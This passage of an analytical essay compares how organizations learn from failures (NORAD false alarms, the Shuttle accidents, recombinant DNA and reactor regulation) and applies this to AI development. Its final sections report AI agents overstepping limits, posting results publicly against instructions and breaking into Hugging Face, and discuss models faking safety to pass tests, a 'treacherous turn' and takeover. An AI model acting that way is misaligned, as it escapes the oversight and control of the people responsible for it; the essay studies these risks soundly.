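The military then learned a good deal. NORAD added checks to its messages and a display of what it was sending, and it stopped sending routine tests in the format of a real warning. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The separate test facility, once considered too expensive, opened in September 1980. Approval took less than two months, instead of the 12 to 18 that were normal for such equipment. GAO, the congressional audit office, later put the cost of fixing the 46-cent chip and the test procedures,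 and of adding a test facility, at more than $16 million.

NORAD drew too narrow a lesson from the November alarm, treating it as a problem of test data getting into the warning computer. In June the false numbers came from a different place, so nothing NORAD had done about test data could stop them. If investigators had looked for every way a false number could reach a commander's screen, they might have noticed that one broken component could make the routine messages report an attack. Sagan similarly thought that the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, and that officials who blamed a tape or a chip had avoided looking for those faults.

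Secretary of Defense Harold Brown was more candid than Sagan's general picture suggests. He warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert." According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, NORAD had dealt with the known causes by 1985, but false events continued, as Brown had warned. The military had learned more about handling false alarms than about preventing them. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, though it had the previous November, and the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair later wrote that the warning failures after 1980 did not set off alert measures.

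Perrow thought that the people who choose the convenient explanation are often more senior than the ones Sagan emphasized. In *Normal Accidents* he argued that blaming the operators suits those who own and run a system, because blaming the design could force them to shut it down or rebuild it, and blaming management would threaten their own positions. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) reports that he returned to the subject in 2009, alluding to the misuse of bureaucratic power as a cause of some accidents. Investigators therefore have reason to be suspicious when an inquiry by the owners blames a junior employee, but they still need to investigate, because junior employees do sometimes cause accidents.

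### How Challenger's engineers came to accept the damage

Sagan's obstacles mostly involve people who lack information or have a reason to hide it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organization can misread its warnings even when people share information and follow the rules. She called this process the normalization of deviance. People see something the design does not allow, examine it, decide it is acceptable and carry on. When no disaster follows, they come to regard the anomaly as normal and judge the next one against this new standard.

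Vaughan studied the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. She repeatedly found the same sequence. After a flight produced a sign of danger, engineers formally acknowledged that the risk was greater than they had thought, reviewed the evidence, and formally accepted the risk, and the Shuttle flew again.

The engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but it eroded one on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981. They investigated, found that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and concluded that the joint was safe. After that, they asked how much damage there was instead of whether there was any. As more flights came back with eroded rings, they compared the damage with their limit and with earlier flights, and usually found it similar to what they had seen before.

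In January 1985, after a very cold night in Florida, gas got past a primary ring and eroded it to a depth of about a third of its radius. NASA managers treated the remaining two thirds as a safety margin. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, later objected that it was not one, because the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Three months after the January flight, a primary ring in another joint failed to seal, and the gas damaged the backup too. This time NASA imposed a formal launch constraint, but a manager waived it for each later flight.

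On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The booster seals failed the next morning and seven people died.

The evidence linking cold to ring damage was stronger than it looked. The engineers concentrated on the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather, so temperature seemed to explain little. The link becomes clear when the undamaged flights are included. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters engineers could inspect, four had launched with the joints below 65°F, and all four had damage in the main booster joints. Only three of the 19 warmer flights had such damage. If temperature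 had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. Choosing the cutoff after seeing the data makes such a figure look more impressive than it is, but the pattern was strong enough to justify a delay.

*Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) quotes the presidential commission's conclusion that neither Thiokol nor NASA "responded adequately to internal warnings about the faulty seal design." Without contesting that finding, Vaughan disputed the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, the warnings looked mixed, weak or routine to the people who received them, and each decision followed NASA's procedures. If managers had knowingly gambled, NASA could remedy the problem by replacing them. But if Vaughan was right, new managers would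 probably come to accept the same damage unless NASA changed what counted as enough evidence to fly.

Her concept is easy to misuse in hindsight. Most of the problems behind the Shuttle's thousands of waivers never destroyed anything, and an organization that treated every accepted anomaly as a sign of disaster would never fly. An anomaly is understood, rather than merely familiar, if the explanation for it predicts what happens next. Thiokol's engineers thought they knew how far the erosion could go, but in April 1985 it went further. This showed that their explanation was wrong, and NASA should have stopped flying until it had a better one.

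### What NASA had retained by 2003

NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, adding a third O-ring and heaters. The Shuttle then completed 87 missions without losing one to a failed seal. In that respect, NASA learned from the accident and retained the lesson.

NASA handled the foam on the external fuel tank much as it had handled the O-rings. The original requirements did not allow debris to hit the Shuttle, but it kept returning safely after foam strikes, and managers gradually came to regard the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters. NASA began to look for the cause but kept flying.

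In January 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers tried to get images of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down. *High reliability organizations* calls the managers' response an error of simplification, since they treated the strike like the many earlier debris strikes. The wing failed during reentry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

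NASA had retained the lesson about the seal but had largely lost the more general one, that a crew's survival does not show that the damage was acceptable. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers in effect had to prove that it was unsafe to fly. In 2003, they had to show that Columbia was in danger before they could get the pictures that would have shown whether it was. The joint had to be redesigned only once, but the standard of proof would last only if managers kept insisting on it. In the 17 years between the accidents, many of the staff changed, the agency was short of money, and every successful flight made the standard seem less necessary.

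### The exchange of 1994

Sagan's book set off a dispute, and in 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a set of replies to it. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits Sagan as the first to present the two schools as rivals, one optimistic and one pessimistic.

In his article "A Strawman Speaks Up," La Porte regarded the Berkeley research as a follow-up to Perrow's work and rejected the idea that the two were rivals. Rochlin, who joined La Porte in answering Perrow, had already worried that their label, "high reliability," would mislead people by suggesting that an organization had met some absolute standard. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

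On this reading, a near miss at SAC does not refute high-reliability theory, because nobody claimed that organizations seeking reliability always achieve it. But this reply also makes the theory harder to test, and the same problem arises with the Shuttle. Bourrier notes that the Berkeley researchers never considered NASA a high-reliability organization, so they can reasonably say that its accidents don't count against the theory. Their case would be stronger if they published, before any accident, a list of the organizations the theory covers.

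Perrow was not willing to be the founder of high-reliability theory. He praised Sagan for bringing the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity" and suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or growing too close to the people they studied to judge them. The concern is fair, since the researchers lived aboard the ships and depended on the crews' trust. But Perrow and Sagan relied largely on documents written after something had gone wrong, which seldom describe ordinary days when the safeguards worked. In his own contribution, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", Sagan called for more attention to conflicting interests within and among organizations, which neither school had made central.

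Some of the disagreement may come from the kinds of work each side studied. A carrier crew lands aircraft day after day and soon finds out whether a new procedure helps. NORAD had never seen a real missile attack, and SAC had never carried out a nuclear strike, so both could hold mistaken beliefs about their most important task for decades. The Berkeley researchers' optimism could be justified for errors that produce frequent feedback, and Sagan's pessimism for rare errors, which include catastrophic failures.

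### Luck or working defenses

Sagan's facts can also support the opposite conclusion. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the near misses he collected could show either how lucky the United States had been or how well its defenses worked. They add that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years.

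Official bodies disagreed in the same way about the false warnings. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly," because people recognized the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both statements fit what happened on 3 June.

One way to choose between the readings is to ask what stopped each event from getting worse. In June 1980 it was a defense designed for the purpose. Engineers had built the warning system so that satellites would detect a missile's heat and radars would separately track the missile itself, and officers trusted the absence of both signals over the numbers on their screens. At Thule it was partly luck, since nobody had arranged for the bomber to miss the radar. But luck alone did not prevent a nuclear explosion, because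 the designers had tried to make the bombs safe in a crash. A single near miss can therefore support both readings, so it makes more sense to judge each safeguard separately than to label the whole event.

The number of safeguards left also matters. After the Goldsboro crash, a government engineer concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. If several safeguards fail and one holds, the event should lower confidence in the weapon's safety, even though an optimist can say that the defenses worked because the switch was one of them. Confidence should fall further if whatever defeated the other safeguards could also have defeated the last.

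Hart and Goldwater give unusually good figures on how often alarms got past the first stages of checking. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to assess detections that might have threatened North America. They held four of the next, more serious kind, and none of the last kind, which would have included the president. If the same share of alarms, about 4 in 147, passed the next stage, the last kind of conference would happen about once every 14 years. This estimate is rough, because officers called one of the four conferences mainly to end the June incident. The steep decline favors the view that the defenses worked. But the calculation assumes that an alarm that has passed one stage is no more likely than any other to pass the next, and Sagan's main worry was a single fault that would get past several stages at once.

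Sagan suggested that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A coincidence with a test was plausible. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them looked threatening enough for officers to call one of the four more serious conferences. The faulty chip caused its false alarm eleven weeks later. If the two events had happened on the same night, the sensors would have shown real missiles, and officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the numbers on the screen. The military could test whether officers would still recognize the false warning by including such a combination in an exercise without telling the participants in advance. Hart and Goldwater also raised the reverse problem, that officers used to erroneous data might be slow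 to recognize a real attack.

The evidence on the false warnings supports a qualified version of the optimists' view. The defenses worked by a comfortable margin in peacetime, but nobody showed that they would have worked in a crisis. Thule gives the optimists less support, because the defense itself was a source of the danger and SAC seems not to have known it. Sagan's argument about learning doesn't depend on how close either event came to war. Even if NORAD was in no danger of starting a war in November 1979, it could still have drawn too narrow a lesson.

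Better evidence would require a complete record of small failures, including the many that a safeguard stopped immediately. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of when its own equipment sent out false information. Its spokesmen told the senators that such errors might happen two or three times a year.

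## A middle position: limit the possible damage first, then learn

High-reliability theorists and their critics disagree mainly about how well organizations learn from small errors. Some other political scientists focused on how much damage an error could do. They argued that people can keep learning by trial and error, even with a hazardous technology, if they first make sure they can survive the errors.

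Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, examined how the United States dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic research, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They found several sensible strategies, although they had expected to find that regulators had botched the job. No regulator had applied all of the strategies fully.

Regulators who combine these strategies begin by protecting against the worst outcome, with stricter precautions than the likely danger seems to require. They then deliberately test the most serious possibilities and monitor what happens in use. Because they can't study every risk at once, they decide which uncertainties matter most. As evidence arrives, they relax or tighten the precautions.

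Containment is the best form of protection because it limits the damage whatever the cause of the accident. It can also make a lesson worth more than the loss from the failure that led to it. When failures are rare, a lesson may be worth as little as 0.04C, far less than the loss C from the first failure. If containment cuts that first loss to 0.01C, while a later, uncontained failure would still cause a loss of C, the same lesson is worth four times the first loss. This assumes that people can learn what they need to know about an uncontained failure from a contained one.

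### Strict rules for recombinant DNA, relaxed in stages

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg proposed to insert DNA from a virus that can cause tumors in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human intestine. This would have been the first experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Colleagues feared that an infected laboratory worker might start an epidemic of an unknown disease, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and they voluntarily did. Scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded such research, issued a formal version in June 1976.

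The NIH prohibited six kinds of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms into the environment. It required stricter containment for permitted experiments with greater possible hazards. The most hazardous of these needed a laboratory with air locks, shower rooms and a system for decontaminating the air. In the more dangerous experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and most used a strain called *E. coli* K-12. A broken air lock would not help the bacteria survive outside, so these two safeguards were less exposed to common-cause failure than two identical ones.

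With the limits in place, researchers tested the assumptions behind them. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, and all the bacteria died within a few days. Over two years, researchers repeatedly tested the stools of 64 people who worked with K-12 under ordinary laboratory precautions, and never found K-12. The NIH also paid for an experiment in which scientists tried to create a dangerous organism. They put the DNA of a virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus alone.

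The NIH loosened its rules in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, and by the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment. Some critics thought it had moved too fast. They pointed out that the one infection in the mice followed a route to disease that did not exist without gene splicing. They also suspected that scientists had united once Congress threatened to regulate them. Morone and Woodhouse thought that self-interest played some part, but they gave more weight to researchers' ability to contain and measure the risks.

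The case is good evidence that regulators can start with strict rules and relax them sensibly. It is weaker evidence that they would have tightened the rules in time if the tests had gone badly, because the danger turned out to be small and the containment never had to hold a dangerous organism.

### How nuclear power outgrew its containment

American reactor safety began with the same idea. From 1947 a committee of leading scientists advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then oversaw reactors, to keep them far from cities. When General Electric wanted to build a reactor near Schenectady, New York, its scientists proposed enclosing it in a gas-tight steel sphere. By the late 1950s the AEC required every reactor to have a containment building that could withstand the "maximum credible accident", the worst that engineers considered realistic.

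Then customers began ordering much larger reactors. The largest reactor operating in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts. In 1963 customers ordered three that were two to three times as powerful, and in 1966 they ordered 21 that were about six times as powerful. Because a reactor takes years to build, they committed to the largest size before they could have learned much from the intermediate ones.

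In a reactor this large, a melted core might burn through the floor of the containment building, or pressure might burst the walls. The AEC considered several remedies, including a water-cooled steel device to catch the core, but none covered every possibility. In 1967 it decided to keep the large reactors without a guaranteed limit on damage and to rely mainly on preventing meltdowns, with more backups and larger emergency cooling systems.

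This made regulation much harder. Instead of determining whether a building would survive the worst accident, the AEC now had to think of every sequence of failures that might cause a meltdown, and nobody could prove that the list was complete. The AEC also neglected one of the most important uncertainties, how melted cores behave. Researchers stopped studying it on the argument that meltdowns were not going to happen.

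Prevention failed at Three Mile Island in 1979 because the accident followed a sequence that regulators had not foreseen. But the containment building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the core. The presidential commission thought the building would probably have prevented a large release even after a complete meltdown. Containment may have been a more reliable limit on damage than the AEC feared in 1967, but regulators got much of their evidence from an accident instead of tests.

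Morone and Woodhouse attribute the contrast with genetic research mainly to the nature of the two technologies. That gives too little weight to the decision not to restrict reactors in a similar way. As they acknowledge, the equivalent of the NIH's prohibitions would have been to limit reactors to a size that virtually guaranteed containment, or to allow larger ones only in very remote areas. Either rule would have made nuclear electricity more expensive, but it would have preserved the conditions for learning.

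### Wildavsky on the cost of precaution

Precautions can also cost lives. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky distinguished anticipation (preventing harm) from resilience (recovering from harm and learning from it). He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better.

One of his reasons is that a rule against new hazards can prolong old ones. American farmers, for example, once sprayed fruit with arsenic compounds, later adopted DDT and similar chemicals, and then turned to pesticides that break down much faster. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that the average consumer had less to fear from pesticides in the 1980s than in the 1960s. If the government had demanded proof of safety before every change, farmers might have gone on using arsenic for longer. But this trial and error harmed people and wildlife, and persuasive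 evidence against DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

His other main reason is that wealth makes people safer by paying for better food, housing and medical care. In an Econlib encyclopedia entry written with Adam Wildavsky, he called it "a rule without exception" that people in rich nations are on average far healthier and live far longer. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, summarizes the test he drew from this, that a safety regulation must save more people than it kills.

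A comparison between countries can't show that any particular regulation fails the test, since rich countries also have many safety rules. Estimates for individual measures are more useful. Morone and Woodhouse cite a study that put the cost of saving one life at $140,000 for highway safety programs and $3 billion for a device that removes hydrogen from reactors. If both figures are right, and highway programs could use more money equally well, the money needed to save one life with the reactor device would save more than 21,000 lives on the roads.

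Extra precautions may not make a plant safer. Wildavsky and Nichols warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that a reactor's safety systems can interfere with one another, much as the bomber stationed over Thule could have disabled the radar it was there to monitor.

Wildavsky also objected to caution as a general rule. In his letter after Three Mile Island, he argued that a risk assessment already gives more weight to worse outcomes, so anyone who then says "Let's be conservative" is counting the same danger twice. This is a fair criticism of permanent caution, but it has less force against precautions that regulators intend to revise, because an initial assessment may leave out the value of being able to choose again later. A strict rule left the NIH that choice because the agency could relax it, whereas it could not have undone an epidemic.

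On irreversible harm, Wildavsky was closer to Morone and Woodhouse than his attacks on precaution suggest. Resilience requires that enough people and resources remain for a recovery. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if people believed the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". In the letter, Wildavsky applied a similar idea to energy. He wanted a variety of sources, so that the country could cope if any one of them failed, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were likely to dominate the industry. This too is a ceiling, but on dependence rather than on the size of an accident.

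### Collingridge on keeping technologies correctable

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, explained why people so often miss the chance to set limits. Early in a technology's development, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviews his work.

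Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict the harms, so he looked for choices that would be easy to correct. He preferred technologies whose faults people could discover quickly and remedy cheaply, and which needed little money up front, so that abandoning them would waste less. He associated inflexible technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure, and he applied these indicators to nuclear power and the Space Shuttle. He advised people to keep alternatives open and to avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps.

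Correcting the designs of large reactors late added to the labor needed to build them. A 1974 AEC study projected that reactors due to open in the early 1980s would need 8.5 hours of labor per kilowatt to build, compared with 3.5 for those of the early 1970s. Morone and Woodhouse attribute part of the increase to design changes meant to make accidents less likely.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but didn't explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against more powerful interests. Another limit of his approach is that a decision can be easy to reverse even when its effects are not. After the United States banned most uses of ozone-damaging fluorocarbons in aerosol sprays, the gases already released kept rising toward the upper atmosphere, which they can take up to ten years to reach.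 A government therefore needs to limit the possible damage as well as make decisions it can reverse.

### When the strategy works

Regulators can rely on such a ceiling only if they know it before the trial begins. The biologists could estimate theirs because they feared a specific event, the escape of an organism, and could choose bacteria unlikely to survive it. Manufacturers had used fluorocarbons since the 1930s, but chemists did not suspect them of harming the ozone layer until 1973. Nobody could have limited that damage in advance, because nobody had imagined it. This is Perrow's objection to high-reliability theory in another form, and it applies to the middle position too. But limiting a technology's scale gives some protection even against dangers that nobody has thought of.

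Feedback also has to arrive before people commit themselves. Suppose a product takes 20 years to cause visible harm and its use doubles every two years. By the time the first users fall ill, about a thousand times as many people will be using it. Something like this could have happened with synthetic chemicals. Cancer typically appears 20 to 30 years after exposure, and Morone and Woodhouse note that manufacturers produced about ten times as many such chemicals between 1965 and 1985 as in all earlier history.

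Finally, someone has to be willing to act on bad news. Many people in the nuclear industry believed that proposing a safer design would hurt them, because regulators might then order expensive changes to existing plants. One remedy is to decide beforehand what evidence would justify going further. *Technology Governance* describes this approach for gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Researchers would work in phases, from the first plan to monitoring after release, and set criteria in advance for entering the next phase. Such criteria help only if managers can't easily waive them, the way NASA managers waived the launch constraint on the Shuttle's booster seals.

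La Porte and Consolini thought that for some operations even this strategy is not enough. Air traffic controllers handle full-scale traffic every day and cannot learn from small collisions first, so they have to avoid errors from the start. Morone and Woodhouse answered an earlier version of La Porte's argument by saying that people can nearly eliminate errors only where they have almost complete information and there are few ways to go wrong. They considered air traffic control a rare exception and thought errors were unavoidable in the technologies they had studied.

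Both arguments are sound, and together they leave the hard case of a technology that people understand too poorly to run without errors and whose damage they cannot limit. The remaining choices are to ban it, keep it small, or find a version that fails safely, as engineers were trying to do in the 1980s with reactors whose cores were designed not to melt. AI developers' pauses and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) belong to this middle position only if the developers can also show how much damage a failure could do.

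## Two views of AI development: gradual learning or one decisive attempt

Whether AI developers need a limit on the damage depends on how they expect their systems to fail. If failures start small and grow gradually, a developer can learn from each one before a worse one becomes possible. But if the first really serious failure could leave no chance to recover and try again, the developer has to get safety right without having seen such a failure. OpenAI and Anthropic have built their plans mainly on gradual learning. Some of their critics, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect developers to get only one decisive attempt.

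### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI defended iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap. On that view, a developer can only practice for the leap by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they look, as OpenAI says it did when it initially decided not to release the language model GPT-2. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

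Real use can reveal failures that no laboratory test would. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) gives an example. Some OpenAI staff were using a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and it did things that the company's tests had not caught. Once, for instance, it submitted its results to a public website although it had been told to post them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. Then it restored limited access. By the formula N(*p* − *q*)C, the benefit of learning from these failures far outweighed the harm, since they apparently did little damage and many later sessions could benefit.

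OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with known problems, but weak evidence about problems that had not yet appeared. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior.

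A developer can learn from its mistakes with less harm by limiting who uses a new system. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it could test models too risky for ordinary release in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies they had developed. OpenAI also argued that gradual release helps society adapt. A school or a security team can adjust more easily to a slightly better system than to one that appears after years of secret development.

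Anthropic has put less weight on public release and more on research with the most capable models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it argued that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability, so researchers would need such systems to study those problems. If the evidence suggested that nobody could make advanced AI safe, Anthropic thought its job would be to show this and raise the alarm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

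Neither company treats experience with one model as proof that the next will be safe. OpenAI called such insights "useful but not definitive for future systems". Developers must therefore decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized the 2025 statement for tipping the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. NASA's managers had set a similar standard for the engineers who worried about Columbia. But a company can deploy models iteratively and still demand positive evidence of safety before each step.

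### What the companies have qualified since July 2026

OpenAI has come much closer to demanding such evidence. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and a forthcoming model showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. It was also holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as people intend. This was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

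In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind* and wrote that confidence in safety has to limit how fast developers scale up their systems. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also expected that, on the current path, the next few years would bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones, which undercuts the 2025 argument's reliance on steady progress.

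Later that month, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. In November, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people) may become, and that companies have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be or who would check compliance.

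OpenAI still supports iterative deployment and defended it again in July. The qualification is also not entirely new. OpenAI had already said in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that nobody should deploy superintelligence without robust ways to align and control it. In 2026, it began to apply a similar condition to training, before a model reaches any user.

Anthropic has changed its conduct more than its argument. It once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next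 model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted to meet a higher standard of alignment and security and was not reacting to an incident, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the view that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, six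 weeks makes little difference by itself.

### The argument from a single critical attempt

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered threats that would destroy humanity or permanently cripple its potential. "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error," he wrote, because no one could learn from such an error. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that human institutions and intuitions developed to deal with smaller, more familiar risks. He estimated a chance of about one in ten that AI with the wrong goals would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, a personal judgment based on little direct evidence.

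This argument doesn't apply to many terrible outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential risks from disasters that affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery. Survivors of such a disaster could still learn from it, so N would be greater than zero, even though they might not think the lesson was worth the harm.

Yudkowsky turned the general point into a claim about engineering in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He did not regard the problem as impossible in principle. He thought that a textbook from a hundred years in the future might contain fairly simple methods that work, but that people would not get the retries they normally need to discover such methods.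 In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but usually cannot reach for repairs after launch. (The comparison understates their worry, because NASA could launch another probe after it lost the Mars Polar Lander.)

The argument has four main premises:

1. Some failures of AI would leave nobody able to try again. This is mostly about the technology, but also about how much damage society can withstand.
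2. Safety therefore has to hold on the first system able to cause such a failure. This follows from the previous premise if somebody builds the system. Whether somebody does is up to companies and governments.
3. Earlier systems differ from that one in the respects that matter for safety. This is about the technology, although companies choose how large a step to take between systems.
4. A capable system may behave well only while it could not win by behaving badly. This is about the technology.

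If these premises are true, even a company as disciplined as a carrier crew would be in trouble. In Sagan's argument, organizations fail to learn from evidence they already have, whereas here the evidence they most need does not exist until it is too late. A developer cannot safely test whether a system would seize power when it has a real chance to, because the test would have to give it that chance.

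Companies still have some influence over how much each system differs from the last, and they could take smaller steps than reactor customers did in the 1960s. Yudkowsky doubts that restraint by one developer would be enough, because others would build the dangerous system later. He and Soares want governments to halt the work internationally.

The premise about strategic good behavior has hardly any counterpart in the older literature on accidents. The Shuttle's O-rings, for example, did not seal better when engineers were watching. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the danger a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and stops once they no longer can.

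Good behavior may then be almost worthless as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is only pretending to be safe. A pretender that never slips will pass every test, just as a safe model would, so passing tests leaves the chance at 20%. But if a pretender slips in one test out of a hundred on average, passing 300 independent tests lowers the chance to about 1%. How much a developer can learn from tests therefore depends on how well its models can pretend.

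Amodei has questioned whether models are likely to have goals that would make them pretend. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he objected that pessimists rely on the hidden assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, while the models developers train behave in more varied ways. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology* replied that this was "a carefully argued conclusion" rather than a hidden assumption. The behavior of present models is some evidence for Amodei's view, but his opponents' claim is about more capable systems under stronger training. The evidence is weaker the more those systems differ from present ones.

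### Christiano's reply and the rejoinder

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn useful things before then. Researchers can reproduce alignment failures on a small scale, test which methods prevent them, and measure how well they understand what happens inside a model. In his view, they can use much the same research and development methods as other engineers.

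Christiano did see one important difference between AI and most engineering, where makers have to solve a problem because their product won't work otherwise. An AI company can build a powerful system without having solved alignment, because its work on weaker systems doesn't force it to do so or clearly show which experiments resemble the real danger. Christiano concluded that this makes the institutional problem much harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one. His view shifts much of the difficulty from the technology to the organizations, where the findings of Sagan and Vaughan are less encouraging.

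Failures may also come in a range of sizes. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that extremely capable AI will probably be preceded by slightly worse AI that already has large effects. Specifically, he predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If he is right, less capable systems will probably cause smaller disasters first, and people will have some time to respond. Even so, in 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%.

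Soares gave one rejoinder in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work well in many new areas but its good behavior will not extend to them, which he calls the "sharp left turn". Many safeguards that developers had learned to rely on with weaker systems could then fail together from this common cause. Soares has also doubted that people would act on a smaller disaster, noting that even a pandemic that killed millions did not persuade governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. This second objection is about institutions, so it would apply even if Christiano were entirely right about the technology.

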